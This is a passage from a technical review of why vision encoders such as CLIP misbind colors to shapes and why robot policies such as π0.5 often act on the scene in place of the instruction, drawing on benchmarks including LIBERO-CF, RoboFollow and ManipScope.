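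BLIP and X-VLM did much better than CLIP on the photographs, choosing the right caption in 88% and 87% of cases. These scores may overstate how well the models bind attributes, because a model can sometimes reject the wrong caption without looking at the image, for example when the caption describes a crouching door. Lewis and colleagues raise this objection to several earlier tests, and it is one reason they used shapes that can plausibly have any color.

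### Training with swapped captions

If the training batches are the problem, adding similar but incorrect captions and images to them should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on batches that included captions with swapped words and images similar to the right one. Its score on swapped attributes rose from 62% to 71%. When it had to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions, a test with a chance score of 20%, its score rose from 46% to 86%. The smaller gain on attributes suggests that a model can learn to spot disordered captions without learning much about which attribute belongs to which object.

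Further training can also teach a model specific color-shape pairs without teaching it to bind colors to shapes. When Lewis and colleagues trained CLIP on their two-object images, it scored 87% on the pairs in its training set and 0.25% on new ones. The second score is so far below chance that the model must have almost always rejected the new pairs, much as the first gSCAN network avoided red squares.

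### Pairing information inside CLIP

CLIP could score poorly because its image vectors don't contain information about which color goes with which shape, or because its image and text vectors both contain this information but in forms that don't match. Koishigarina and colleagues set out to distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers trained probes to read the color or other attribute of a given object from CLIP's vector for a two-object scene. The probes were right 95% to 99% of the time on image vectors and 99% to 100% of the time on text vectors. Random guessing would give 12% to 25%, but this baseline is too low because a vector that lists both colors without the pairing already narrows the choice to two. When the researchers trained encoders to recognize attributes without linking them to objects, probes still reached 66% on images and 85% on text. Probes did much better on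 CLIP's image vectors, so those vectors do contain pairing information, though the evidence from text is less striking.

A second experiment used crowded scenes of green spheres and red cubes, half of which also contained one red sphere, which added no new color or shape. A classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors could still detect whether the red sphere was present with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. CLIP itself matched these images with captions no better than chance.

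An invented example shows how an image vector and a caption vector can both contain the pairing even though the score for how well they match does not depend on it. Take the summed code (1, 1, 1, 1) and add two entries. The image encoder stores the pairing in the fifth entry, as 1 for a red cube with a blue sphere and −1 for a blue cube with a red sphere, and leaves the sixth at 0. The text encoder stores the same information in the sixth entry and leaves the fifth at 0. The model compares an image with a caption by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. (It also divides by the lengths of the vectors, which are all equal here.) The fifth and sixth entries contribute 0, so both captions score 4. Moving the text encoder's sixth entry to the fifth position raises the right caption's score to 5 and lowers the wrong one's to 3.

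Koishigarina and colleagues made a correction of this kind to the real model. They left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix A that transforms the text vectors, so that the score for an image and a caption became

score = f_image · (A f_text)

Training included captions with swapped attributes. Accuracy on new examples rose from 50–58% to 94–97%. Since the matrix doesn't change the image vectors, they must already have contained the pairing information. For these images, much of CLIP's failure therefore lay in how it aligned images with text. The correction helped much less with the photographs with swapped attributes, where accuracy rose from 63% to 69%. Photographs may have other problems that realigning the vectors can't fix.

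### A rule for new pairs

CLIP's vectors may encode which color goes with which shape without following any simple rule for the pairing. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that CLIP's vector for a scene is approximately the sum of one vector for each object. When they subtracted one object's vector and added another's, the result closely matched the scene with the first object replaced by the second.

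Researchers trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its attributes, then tested them on objects left out of training. The predicted vectors usually encoded the right colors and shapes, but accuracy never exceeded 20% when reading whole objects from the predicted image vectors. CLIP seems to represent each familiar pairing of color and shape in its own way, which would make it hard for the image and text encoders to agree on an unfamiliar one.

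Encoders that compare one vector with another can overcome this limit. Uselis and colleagues trained new pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes, and the encoders learned to bind when the scenes were varied enough. With 400 possible objects, the encoders needed to see about half before they could reliably recognize the rest. With 2,500 or more, they needed about 30%. With 125,000, accuracy on unseen objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training grew from 30% to 40%.

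The successful encoders had learned something close to multiplication. To see why multiplication helps, let red be 1 and blue −1, and let cube be 1 and sphere −1. Adding up all the numbers gives 0 for both of the scenes with cubes and spheres. Multiplying color by shape within each object and then adding gives

- red cube and blue sphere: (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2
- blue cube and red sphere: (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −2

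A single number now distinguishes the scenes. The rule also works for color-shape pairs that never appeared in training, because it needs only the numbers for the individual colors and shapes.

### Models that read the whole image

CLIP compares captions with a single summary vector for each image, while a vision-language model that answers questions about images usually takes the vectors for all the image's patches as input.

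Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much difference this makes. They treat binding as knowing which of all possible objects are in the scene. If O is the list of objects present and Z is the network's representation, the binding information in Z is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone looks at Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The researchers estimated H(O | Z) from the errors of trained probes.

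Huang and colleagues used images that each contained 18 of 64 possible colored shapes, which left 39.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects. In DINOv2, a widely used vision encoder, the summary vector supplied 19.4 bits (48.5%) and the patch vectors supplied 36.8 bits (92.2%). A model that reads only the summary therefore loses about half of the information about which objects are present. A model that reads the patches has access to nearly all of it, though Huang and colleagues point out that it may not use it. They also found that probes recovered less binding information when objects hid one another, which often happens on a cluttered table.

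Vision-language models from 2024 made errors that looked like misbinding. Campbell and colleagues asked four of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to find a target among up to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red circles, the models were always right. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy fell substantially with more objects. People show a similar pattern when they have to answer quickly. The two tasks aren't perfectly comparable, because the easy one required only color, while the hard one also required the models to recognize small letters.

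The researchers therefore also asked the models to list every object in a scene, and counted the scene's "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. The red-key test room contains one triplet, made up of the red ball, the red key and the blue key. A model that loses track of which color goes with which shape could report a blue ball there. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets, as expected if shared features interfere with each other.

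GPT-4v did better when it was shown fewer objects at a time. It identified all the features in a set of six objects 85% of the time when all six were in one image, and every time when each pair had its own image. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was right every time in both conditions, so even in 2024 not every model failed this way in small scenes.

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied how vision-language models successfully bind features. They found that the models use an object's position as a kind of label that links its features, whatever those features are, and traced binding errors directly to failures of this mechanism.

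Researchers in 2026 still treat binding as unsolved. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) calls it a fundamental challenge, particularly for modern vision-language models. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies scenes with several objects of the same kind, where a model may report the color of a neighboring car instead of the car in the question. It warns that this could lead to unsafe action. But Campbell and colleagues tested models that are now more than two years old, so their scores are poor evidence of how often the strongest current models make these mistakes.

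### From encoders to robots

Some robot policies use a vision encoder of this family. Wulff and Cangelosi report that π0.5 uses SigLIP, which is closely related to CLIP and also learns to tell matching captions from others. Ordinary captions should therefore give SigLIP the same weak incentive to represent which color belongs to which shape. GR00T N1.7 instead uses a complete vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason2-2B. In both policies, the part that generates movements receives the camera images only through the backbone, so if the backbone confuses the colors of two objects, the movements will probably reflect that error.

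The link between CLIP's binding errors and a robot's wrong choice is still only an inference. CLIP's worst results come from comparing one image vector with one caption vector, and neither policy chooses an object that way. Their backbones combine detailed information about the image with the words of the instruction, and were trained further after the vision encoder first learned from captions. Wulff and Cangelosi changed only the instructions in their experiments, so they did not test whether the vision encoder binds attributes correctly.

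The behavior of robots is consistent with the inference but doesn't confirm it. In Li and colleagues' task, the agent often first touched an object that matched half of the description. This could happen because the encoder matches colors to the wrong shapes or because the policy follows only one word. In at least one case, the encoder doesn't seem to be the cause. Abbas and Seraj found that when π0.5 went for a Rubik's cube instead of a yellow block, its vision-language part clearly distinguished the two.

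To trace a robot's wrong choice to the encoder, researchers would have to show that the encoder's output matches colors to the wrong shapes in the same episodes where the robot goes to the wrong object, and that correcting the match sends the robot to the right one.

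## Robot policies that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A robot can recognize every object correctly and still go to the wrong one because the instruction barely affects its movements. This happens when its policy has learned to infer the task from the scene's appearance. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses the term "visual shortcuts" for parts of the image that accompany a particular task in training, so that a policy can rely on them instead of the words.

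### When the words are redundant

Robot demonstrations often pair each scene with one task. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chest of drawers, where the likely instruction is to open a drawer. After training on many such demonstrations, a policy can predict the right movement from the image, and the instruction doesn't improve its predictions.

Xu and colleagues show how little a policy loses by ignoring the words. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If it is at most ε, then

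0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ ε

Here H(a | v) is the lowest training loss a policy can reach from the image alone, and H(a | v, ℓ) is the lowest it can reach from the image and the instruction together. If every scene comes with a single instruction, ε is zero, and a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the demonstrations as well as one that uses it.

In the original red-key room, three instructions were equally common in the same scene, so H(ℓ | v) was log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and an agent needed the words to tell which instruction it had been given.

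The bound shows that training permits the shortcut. Xu and colleagues argue that training also favors it, because a rule that uses only the image is simpler and a randomly initialized action module tends to learn it. The bound doesn't prove this claim. Another possible cause is that an instruction usually enters the network as a few dozen vectors, while the images enter as hundreds or thousands.

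### Counting the tasks in each scene

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how far the scenes in a training set give away the task. Their measure, scene entropy, is the uncertainty about the task T that remains once the starting scene S is known:

H(T | S) = −Σ_s p(s) Σ_t p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here p(s) is the share of demonstrations that start from scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. If every task has equally many demonstrations, the formula becomes

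H(T | S) = Σ_s (K_s / K) log₂ K_s

where K_s is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total number of tasks.

Guo and colleagues built a benchmark, also called RoboFollow, with 75 training tasks and six starting scenes. Four scenes have 16 tasks each, one has 7 and one has 4. The calculation is

(64/75) × 4 + (7/75) × 2.81 + (4/75) × 2 ≈ 3.41 + 0.26 + 0.11 = 3.78 bits

This is as much uncertainty as a choice among about 14 equally likely tasks. The average for LIBERO's four groups of tasks is 0.88 bits, equivalent to fewer than two equally likely tasks. That average is misleading because nearly all of it comes from LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene and the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. In LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, the scene always identifies the task.

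### Taking the instruction away

If scene entropy matters, a policy given no instruction should do well where the entropy is near zero and badly on LIBERO-Goal. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran three policies on LIBERO without instructions. The table shows the policies' success rates alongside the entropies that Guo and colleagues calculated.

| Tasks | Scene entropy | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
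|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0 bits | 83.2% | 28.0% | 68.2% |
| Object | 0 bits | 98.2% | 26.8% | 56.6% |
| Long | 0.20 bits | 85.0% | 15.6% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 3.32 bits | 10.0% | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Average | 0.88 bits | 69.1% | 18.5% | 51.7% |
| Average with instructions | | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.9% |

Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeeded on the Goal tasks about as often as if they had picked one of the ten tasks at random. On the other tasks, they usually did the task that the scene suggested. π0 was trained on the same scenes but succeeded much less often without instructions, so low scene entropy allows a policy to rely on the scene but doesn't force it to. Some of the failures may also come from the missing instruction itself, which is an unusual input for these policies.

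The same explanation fits the policy in *LIBERO-PRO* that reached for the salad dressing when its instruction was "xxx". In another trial, the researchers replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup but still asked for the dressing, and the arm grasped the soup. These are single examples, but they show why a standard LIBERO score is weak evidence that a policy follows instructions. The standard test repeats the training tasks with tiny shifts in the objects' positions, so a policy can score over 90% by recognizing the scene and repeating a familiar movement.

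### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

A policy that succeeds without instructions might still follow an instruction that conflicts with its usual behavior. To test this, Fang and colleagues created LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scenes but assigns new tasks that the robot could physically do. The 50 tasks involve objects that had only been in the background, different target objects, longer sequences and objects absent from the fine-tuning data. Each policy had 50 trials per task. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the newly named object and whether it touched the object from the scene's training task. It can touch both in one trial, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%.

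| Policy | Touched the named object | Touched the old object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

All four policies completed the old task far more often than the one in the instruction. They could still manipulate objects, since OpenVLA-OFT finished the old task in more than three quarters of its trials.

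Fang and colleagues then removed the old object from the scenes where the new target had been a background object. Across OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, average contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. This suggests the policies could often find the named object once the old one was gone. Some of the extra contact may have been accidental, because the arm had fewer other objects to hit, but an accidental touch would rarely complete a task. OpenVLA-OFT still touched the named object in only 31.9% of trials, so the old object was not the only cause of its failures.

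A real robot arm showed the same behavior. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical white cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The robot went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to take the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to take the right one. It did much better with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta. Although most of its training had been with Coke, it went to the named can in 19 of 20 trials when asked for Sprite or Fanta.

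The shortcut can also affect when a robot stops. After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, the robot often added the banana when the instruction mentioned only the apple.

A policy that goes to the wrong object in these tests may still be responding to the words. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, three policies followed the scene (OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA), while the π policies mostly went to where the newly named object had been in training. Many of the objects named in LIBERO-CF had never been training targets and so had no such place, which may be why π0.5 went to the old object in those tests.

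How much the scene reveals about the task helps explain which wrong task a policy performs. Chen and colleagues changed instructions or scenes and compared 381 runs of π0.5 with the demonstrations. In 69% of the runs, the robot repeated a familiar behavior instead of the required one. On the Long tasks, where the scene nearly always identifies the task, it usually stayed with the original task. On the Goal tasks, where the scene leaves ten possibilities, changing the instruction often made it switch to another task from its training, though often not the one the instruction described.

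### Adding instructions that the robot could have received

One remedy is to train on data that pairs the same image with different instructions and actions. Collecting such demonstrations by hand is slow, so Glossop and colleagues generate them from existing recordings. Their method, CAST, finds points where the robot could have done something else and prompts a vision-language model for another instruction that would have made sense there. For example, if the robot turned right toward a hallway, the new instruction might be to turn left toward a door. The model also supplies a simple command, such as "turn left", which a separate policy turns into movement.

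Glossop and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on how much the instruction ℓ reveals about the action a, given the observation o:

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

Here c is the simple command. Suppose four commands are equally common at a junction and every instruction there implies exactly one of them. Then the right-hand side is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, so a policy that ignores the instruction can no longer predict the action well. If the robot always goes straight at the junction, the bound is zero.

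Glossop and colleagues tested CAST on a wheeled robot and a robot arm, and it roughly doubled the success rate on both. On the arm, the added data helped only when distractors were present, as expected if the scene was otherwise enough to identify the task. The policy trained without the added data often wavered between two plausible actions, such as putting an object in a pot or on a cloth.

These gains came despite many errors in the generated data. Human judges rated only about 70% of the new instructions as correct, and some of the added movements would probably have ended in a collision. The method also creates no new images, so the policy is never trained on images of what follows from the alternative action.

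Even a few real demonstrations of the alternatives can help. Fang and colleagues tested π0.5 on four less practiced tasks on a real robot. It succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of these tasks, 8 of 40 with one demonstration of each, and 22 of 40 with two.

### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

It is also possible to correct a policy without retraining it. Fang and colleagues' method, counterfactual action guidance, predicts each movement twice, once with the instruction and once without. It then combines the predictions:

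a_guided = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

The difference in parentheses estimates what the instruction contributed. Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy, and a larger value exaggerates the contribution. Suppose the old object is on the left and the named one is on the right. Without the instruction, the policy moves the gripper 10 cm to the left, and with it, 2 cm to the left. The instruction shifts the movement 8 cm to the right, which isn't enough to change its direction. With ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 12 cm and the gripper moves 2 cm to the right.

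The prediction without words can come from the same policy with the instruction removed, or from a second policy trained only on images. On LIBERO-CF, the first option raised π0.5's contact with the named object from 30.8% to 40.5% and its success from 13.2% to 16.8%. The second raised them to 46.3% and 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT improved less, reaching 11.3% contact at best. Guidance also helped on the real robot's four less practiced tasks when π0.5 already had two demonstrations of each, raising successes from 22 to 30 out of 40. The gain from guidance therefore added to the gain from better data.

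Guidance increased the time to compute each chunk of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and setting ω too high made the movements less accurate. Guidance also can't give the policy a skill it lacks.

Guidance did more harm when Zhang and colleagues later tested it with π0.5. It again helped with new requests in LIBERO-CF, but success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. It also slightly reduced how often the arm reached objects that had moved. For the alphabet soup, correct reaches fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the arm mostly closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. If a policy has learned to treat "alphabet soup" as the name of a place, guidance strengthens that mistake by exaggerating the effect of the words.

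Their alternative separates two ways in which the instruction affects movement. The object's name can influence how the network processes the image, which then guides the arm, or the words can influence the action module directly. Zhang and colleagues estimate each effect by blocking its route and measuring how the predicted movement v changes. They then use

v_guided = v + 5v_image − v_direct

This strengthens the effect that passes through the image and removes the direct one. When objects from LIBERO-Object had moved, π0.5 reached the right one in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and kept a 95.2% success rate on the original tasks. The researchers chose the weight of 5 partly on starting positions also used in the evaluation, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

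### When the scene no longer gives away the task

RoboFollow's training scenes rule out the shortcut from the image alone, since most of them have 16 possible tasks. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine policies on 50 simulated demonstrations of each task and tested them at four levels. One of their examples uses a table with red and blue cubes and cylinders of different sizes:

- **L0, familiar:** The robot receives a training instruction, such as one about "the rightmost cube", in the training layout.
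- **L1, objects moved:** The instruction stays the same, but two objects swap places and the rightmost cube is now somewhere else.
- **L2, words recombined:** The layout is the familiar one, but the instruction mentions "the red cube". Training included "red" and "cube" but never that phrase.
- **L3, both:** The layout and the instruction are both new.

The movements needed at every level had appeared in training. Guo and colleagues also score intent and execution separately. The intent score measures whether the robot aims for the right object, relation, route or branch of an "if" instruction, and the execution score measures whether it physically completes each stage. The table shows π0.5's intent scores, including those from a control test without instructions.

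| What the instructions test | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| Object properties | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Object properties, with no instruction given | 16.6 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 19.3 |
| Routes and final orientation | 85.0 | 66.9 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Order, negation and conditions | 84.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 22.9 |

In familiar scenes, π0.5 clearly used the instructions, because its score on object properties fell from 100 to 16.6 without them. But when the instructions used recombined words, it scored only about nine points higher than with no instruction. Its execution score on these instructions was 24.6, not far below its intent score of 32.4, so most of the loss came from choosing the wrong object.

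In a small test on a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with training instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. It never picked up the red cube, and in one trial it went for the blue cube instead. As with gSCAN's yellow squares, the robot had handled the red cube in training, but under another description. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide.

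The failure was even clearer on instructions that used spatial relations. π0 scored 98.2 in the familiar layout and 0.0 after objects moved. In these tests, a robot might have to pick up "the block to the right of the red ball" after the red ball had swapped places with a green one. A policy that treats the whole phrase as the name of one spot on the table would still go to the block at that spot.

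A policy can learn this rule from RoboFollow's training data because each instruction about spatial relations or object properties appears with the same layout, apart from shifts of a centimeter or two. Each phrase therefore corresponds to a fixed location. High scene entropy forces a policy to use the instruction, but not to look for the object described.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

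Guo and colleagues tried several remedies on the object-property tasks. They replaced the vision-language backbone with a stronger one, Qwen3-VL, combined it with GR00T's action module, and also trained that policy to answer questions about the scene. They tried LangForce, a training method designed to tie actions more closely to the text, and a form of guidance that exaggerates the effect of the instruction, as Fang and colleagues' method does. The table shows intent scores.

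| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6 | 75.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| π0.5 with guidance, scale 1.2 | 55.9 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| π0.5 with guidance, scale 1.5 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 28.6 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-VL backbone | 67.9 | 6.3 | 31.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-VL backbone, with questions about the scene | 68.2 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 0.0 |
| LangForce | 65.1 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 |

Before robot training, the stronger backbone correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects in the scene, while π0.5's fine-tuned backbone answered 3. The policy built on the stronger backbone still did worse than π0.5 at every level. This shows that a backbone's ability to answer questions about a scene doesn't guarantee that the policy built on it will make good choices there. It doesn't show that a stronger backbone is harmful, because the action modules also differed.

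Guidance helped on LIBERO-CF but failed here, possibly because of scene entropy. In most LIBERO scenes, the policy makes a consistent prediction without an instruction, so it makes sense to steer away from that prediction. Guo and colleagues argue that in a RoboFollow scene with 16 tasks, the policy can only guess among them without an instruction, so the difference between its predictions with and without one is mostly noise. Guidance therefore seems best suited to correcting a strong habit tied to the scene.

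Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised π0.5's scores at every level but left the gap between familiar and recombined instructions at about 55 points. Training with five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised the score from 72.8 to 79.0 when objects moved, but hardly changed it for recombined words. Guo and colleagues did not test training on more varied layouts.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that training on varied layouts would help policies handle moved objects. They trained π0.5 on pairs of scenes in which the same instruction requires different movements. In LIBERO, they made the second scene by mirroring or shifting the first and replaying the demonstration to match. Average success after objects swapped places rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 trials, with the same number of demonstrations.

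The two scenes in a pair must also look different. When Chen and colleagues mirrored the LIBERO-Object scenes front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The policy could no longer rely on the instruction alone, and the image didn't clearly show which movement the scene required.

CAST and these paired scenes correct different faults in the training data. CAST pairs each image with several instructions, so a policy can't choose the right action from the image alone. Chen and colleagues keep the instruction fixed and vary the scene, which stops the policy from relying only on the words. A robot that has to find the red key in any room probably needs both kinds of variety.

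Making a policy better at following new requests doesn't necessarily make it better at handling moved objects. Zhang and colleagues tested a method from Xu and colleagues that pretrains the action module instead of starting it from random weights. The resulting policy reached the right object more often than π0.5 when the requests were new (50.1% of episodes versus 44.6%), but less often when objects had moved (54.9% versus 62.6%).

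### Developers' evidence for better instruction following

Developers have reported progress with broader training. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents Physical Intelligence's successor to π0.5. The model trains on data from many robots and homes, videos of people, and failed as well as successful attempts. Its input can include detailed instructions for each step, notes on the quality of an episode, and a subgoal image showing how the scene should look a few seconds later.

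Several tests of π0.7 are directly relevant to visual shortcuts. In the training data, robots clearing tables put trash in a trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. The researchers asked π0.7 to swap the two bins. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although they had collected data only for moving food from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tasks. It also followed more instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, and did better with unusual descriptions such as "the object I would use to eat soup".

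This is good evidence that a scene's usual task doesn't have to dominate a robot's behavior, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement. On the microwave task, success depended on subgoal images, which a separate image generator makes from the camera view and the instruction. The generator had therefore already partly interpreted the instruction. The evidence that varied data helps is stronger. When the researchers removed the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks, performance on new short tasks fell much more than when they removed a random 20%.

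π0.7 is still less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, compared with often more than 90% on familiar tasks. These figures count failures of movement as well as wrong choices of object.

The developers' tests and RoboFollow also differ in how the policies are trained beforehand. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 without fine-tuning it for particular tasks, while Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned every policy on a narrow set of demonstrations. Such fine-tuning could teach even a broadly trained policy to rely on fixed places and phrases. Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers fine-tune its latest models in October 2026, so researchers could now test this by fine-tuning one on RoboFollow's 75 tasks and then moving the objects.

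## Testing a robot by changing only the instruction

In an instruction swap, a robot starts from the same state several times, and only the object named in the instruction changes. LIBERO-CF, the benchmark by Fang and colleagues, does this by giving new instructions in familiar scenes. A stricter version names each candidate object in turn, and the robot passes only if it chooses the named object every time.

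One correct choice is weak evidence that a robot follows instructions, because a robot that always picks up the red block will get "pick up the red block" right. Averaging over requests for a red block and a blue block doesn't solve the problem, since that robot is right half the time, and so is one that picks at random. Telling the two apart requires scoring both instructions together from the same starting state, because the robot that always takes red never gets both right, while the random one sometimes does.

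### The odds of passing by luck

Suppose a robot ignores the instruction and picks at random among k objects on each run. Each choice has a 1/k chance of matching the instruction, so over k runs

P(follows every instruction) = (1/k)^k

The chance of picking one particular object every time is also (1/k)^k. Since this could be any of the k objects,

P(picks the same object every time) = k · (1/k)^k

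If the robot picks at random between a red block and a blue block, its two choices are equally likely to be red-red, red-blue, blue-red or blue-blue. Only one of these matches a request for red and then blue, so the chance of following both requests is 1/4. Two of them repeat the same block, so the chance of a repeat is 1/2. With three blocks and three requests, the chance of following every request is 1/27 (3.7%), and the chance of picking the same block every time is 3/27 (11.1%).

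A robot with a fixed preference picks the same object whatever the instruction from 100% of starting states, so it follows every instruction from 0% of them. If a robot follows every instruction from a smaller share of starting states than the random chooser would, it probably has a systematic preference.

### Ten policies and 1,000 starting states

Li and colleagues used this test in ManipScope, a benchmark they released in November 2026. The benchmark runs in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with a two-armed robot and 50 training tasks. The policies had trained on RoboTwin's demonstrations, typically 550 per task. ManipScope tests them in 48 new scenes that reuse familiar objects and skills but change the request, and includes no demonstrations of those scenes.

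Each RoboTwin block task that these tests are based on has a single goal, such as ranking three blocks by size, and every wording of the instruction describes that goal. The policies therefore never needed the instruction to decide which block to handle.

The instruction swaps used ten of the new scenes, with two to four candidate objects each. From every starting state, a policy ran once for each candidate and once with an empty instruction. The policy's choice was the first candidate to move at least 5 cm, so light touches didn't count. In a separate set of trials, the robot touched a wrong object first in 21 successful episodes, but moved it less than 5 cm in 15 of them.

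Li and colleagues tested twelve policies on ten starting states per scene. They left X-VLA out of the combined results because it takes task names instead of ordinary instructions, and they left out their version of π0 because it completed only 2 of 140 episodes on the related training tasks.

| System | Followed every instruction | Moved the same object every time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten policies, 1,000 states | 3.9% | 68% |
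| Random chooser | 16% | 33% |
| GPT-6 agent, 50 states | 88% | 2% |

The figure of 16% for the random chooser is an average over six scenes with two candidates, three with three and one with four:

(6 × 25% + 3 × 3.7% + 1 × 0.4%) / 10 ≈ 16%

The score of the GPT-6 agent, a general-purpose model that controls the robot, shows that the requests were clear and physically possible. The comparison doesn't show which design is better, because the agent used a different interface and received feedback about contacts.

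The policies' preferences also explain some of their ordinary success rates. The table compares the request in ManipScope's standard test with the swapped request. The success rates cover all twelve policies, and the other columns cover the ten in the combined results.

| Standard request | Success rate | Requested object moved first | Swapped request | Requested object moved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
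| Smaller block | 77.0% | 89 of 100 runs | Larger block | 8 of 100 runs |
| Block on the plate | 1.2% | 2 of 100 | Block next to the plate | 99 of 100 |
| Cup on the tray | 2.8% | 12 of 100 | Cup next to the tray | 80 of 100 |
| Block that is not red | 10.1% | 11 of 100 | Block that is not blue | 72 of 100 |

The swap suggests that the policies usually took the smaller block whatever the instruction, so the 77% success rate alone does not show that they understood "smaller".

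### Ruling out other explanations

A policy could also fail these tests because it is clumsy, the scene is unfamiliar, or it lacks a skill. Li and colleagues checked each possibility.

Poor reaching or grasping explains few of the failures. Over 13,200 standard episodes in eleven scenes, the policies failed 9,587 times, and in 84.6% of those failures they moved a wrong object at least 5 cm. When the researchers reran 2,400 episodes and recorded the gripper's state, they found that the robot fully grasped a wrong object in 83% of failed episodes and 5.8% of successful ones. In the scene where the robot had to pick up a block behind a can, however, no candidate object moved 5 cm in 60% of failures, so reaching or grasping was probably a larger problem there.

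To test whether the unfamiliar scenes were the cause, Li and colleagues ran the same swaps on unmodified training tasks. They used two tasks with colored blocks and six policies whose published success rates they could reproduce. When told to pick up the blue block, five of the six never moved it first in 100 runs and moved the red block first in 99.

The result was similar in a task with three blocks of different sizes. When told to pick up the largest block, eight policies moved it first in 1 of 160 runs and the smallest first in 145. In 112 runs, the robot went on to put all three blocks in order of size, as it had learned to do in training.

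The policies generally had the necessary skills. Nine of the ten policies succeeded in at least 70% of episodes on nine or more of the ten related training tasks. Li and colleagues also excluded every case in which a policy succeeded in less than 30% of episodes on a related task. In the remaining cases, policies followed every instruction from only 3.1% of states.

In the size task, ten policies completed the ranking in 161 of 200 runs with the training instructions but in 71 of 200 with an empty instruction. They usually moved the smallest block first in both conditions, so the instruction seems to have helped them carry out the task without determining which block they handled first.

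### The block that comes first in the demonstrations

The preferred objects are the ones handled first in the demonstrations. RoboTwin generates its demonstrations with scripts, which always handle the red block first in the two color tasks and the smallest block first in the size task. Before running the size task, Li and colleagues recorded their prediction that policies would move the smallest block first under every instruction.

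This is good evidence that the policies copied a habit from the demonstrations, but it doesn't establish the cause. The researchers did not retrain any policy on demonstrations with a different order, and the policies may favor the smallest block because it is the easiest to grasp. The demonstrations also don't produce the habit in every policy. π0.5 was reportedly trained on the same ones, yet it moved the blue block first in 15 of the 20 color-task runs where the instruction named that block.

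### Two policies that followed color words

π0.5 also did well in ManipScope's new scene with three colored blocks, where it followed all three instructions from 6 of 10 starting states. LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts video as well as actions, did so from all 10. A random chooser would manage this from only 3.7% of states.

Their success did not extend to other kinds of description. In each of the nine other scenes, which used size, position and negation, LingBot-VA followed every instruction from at most 2 of 10 states, and π0.5 from at most 1. Nine of the ten policies were reportedly trained on the same data, so the data alone can't explain why these two followed color instructions.

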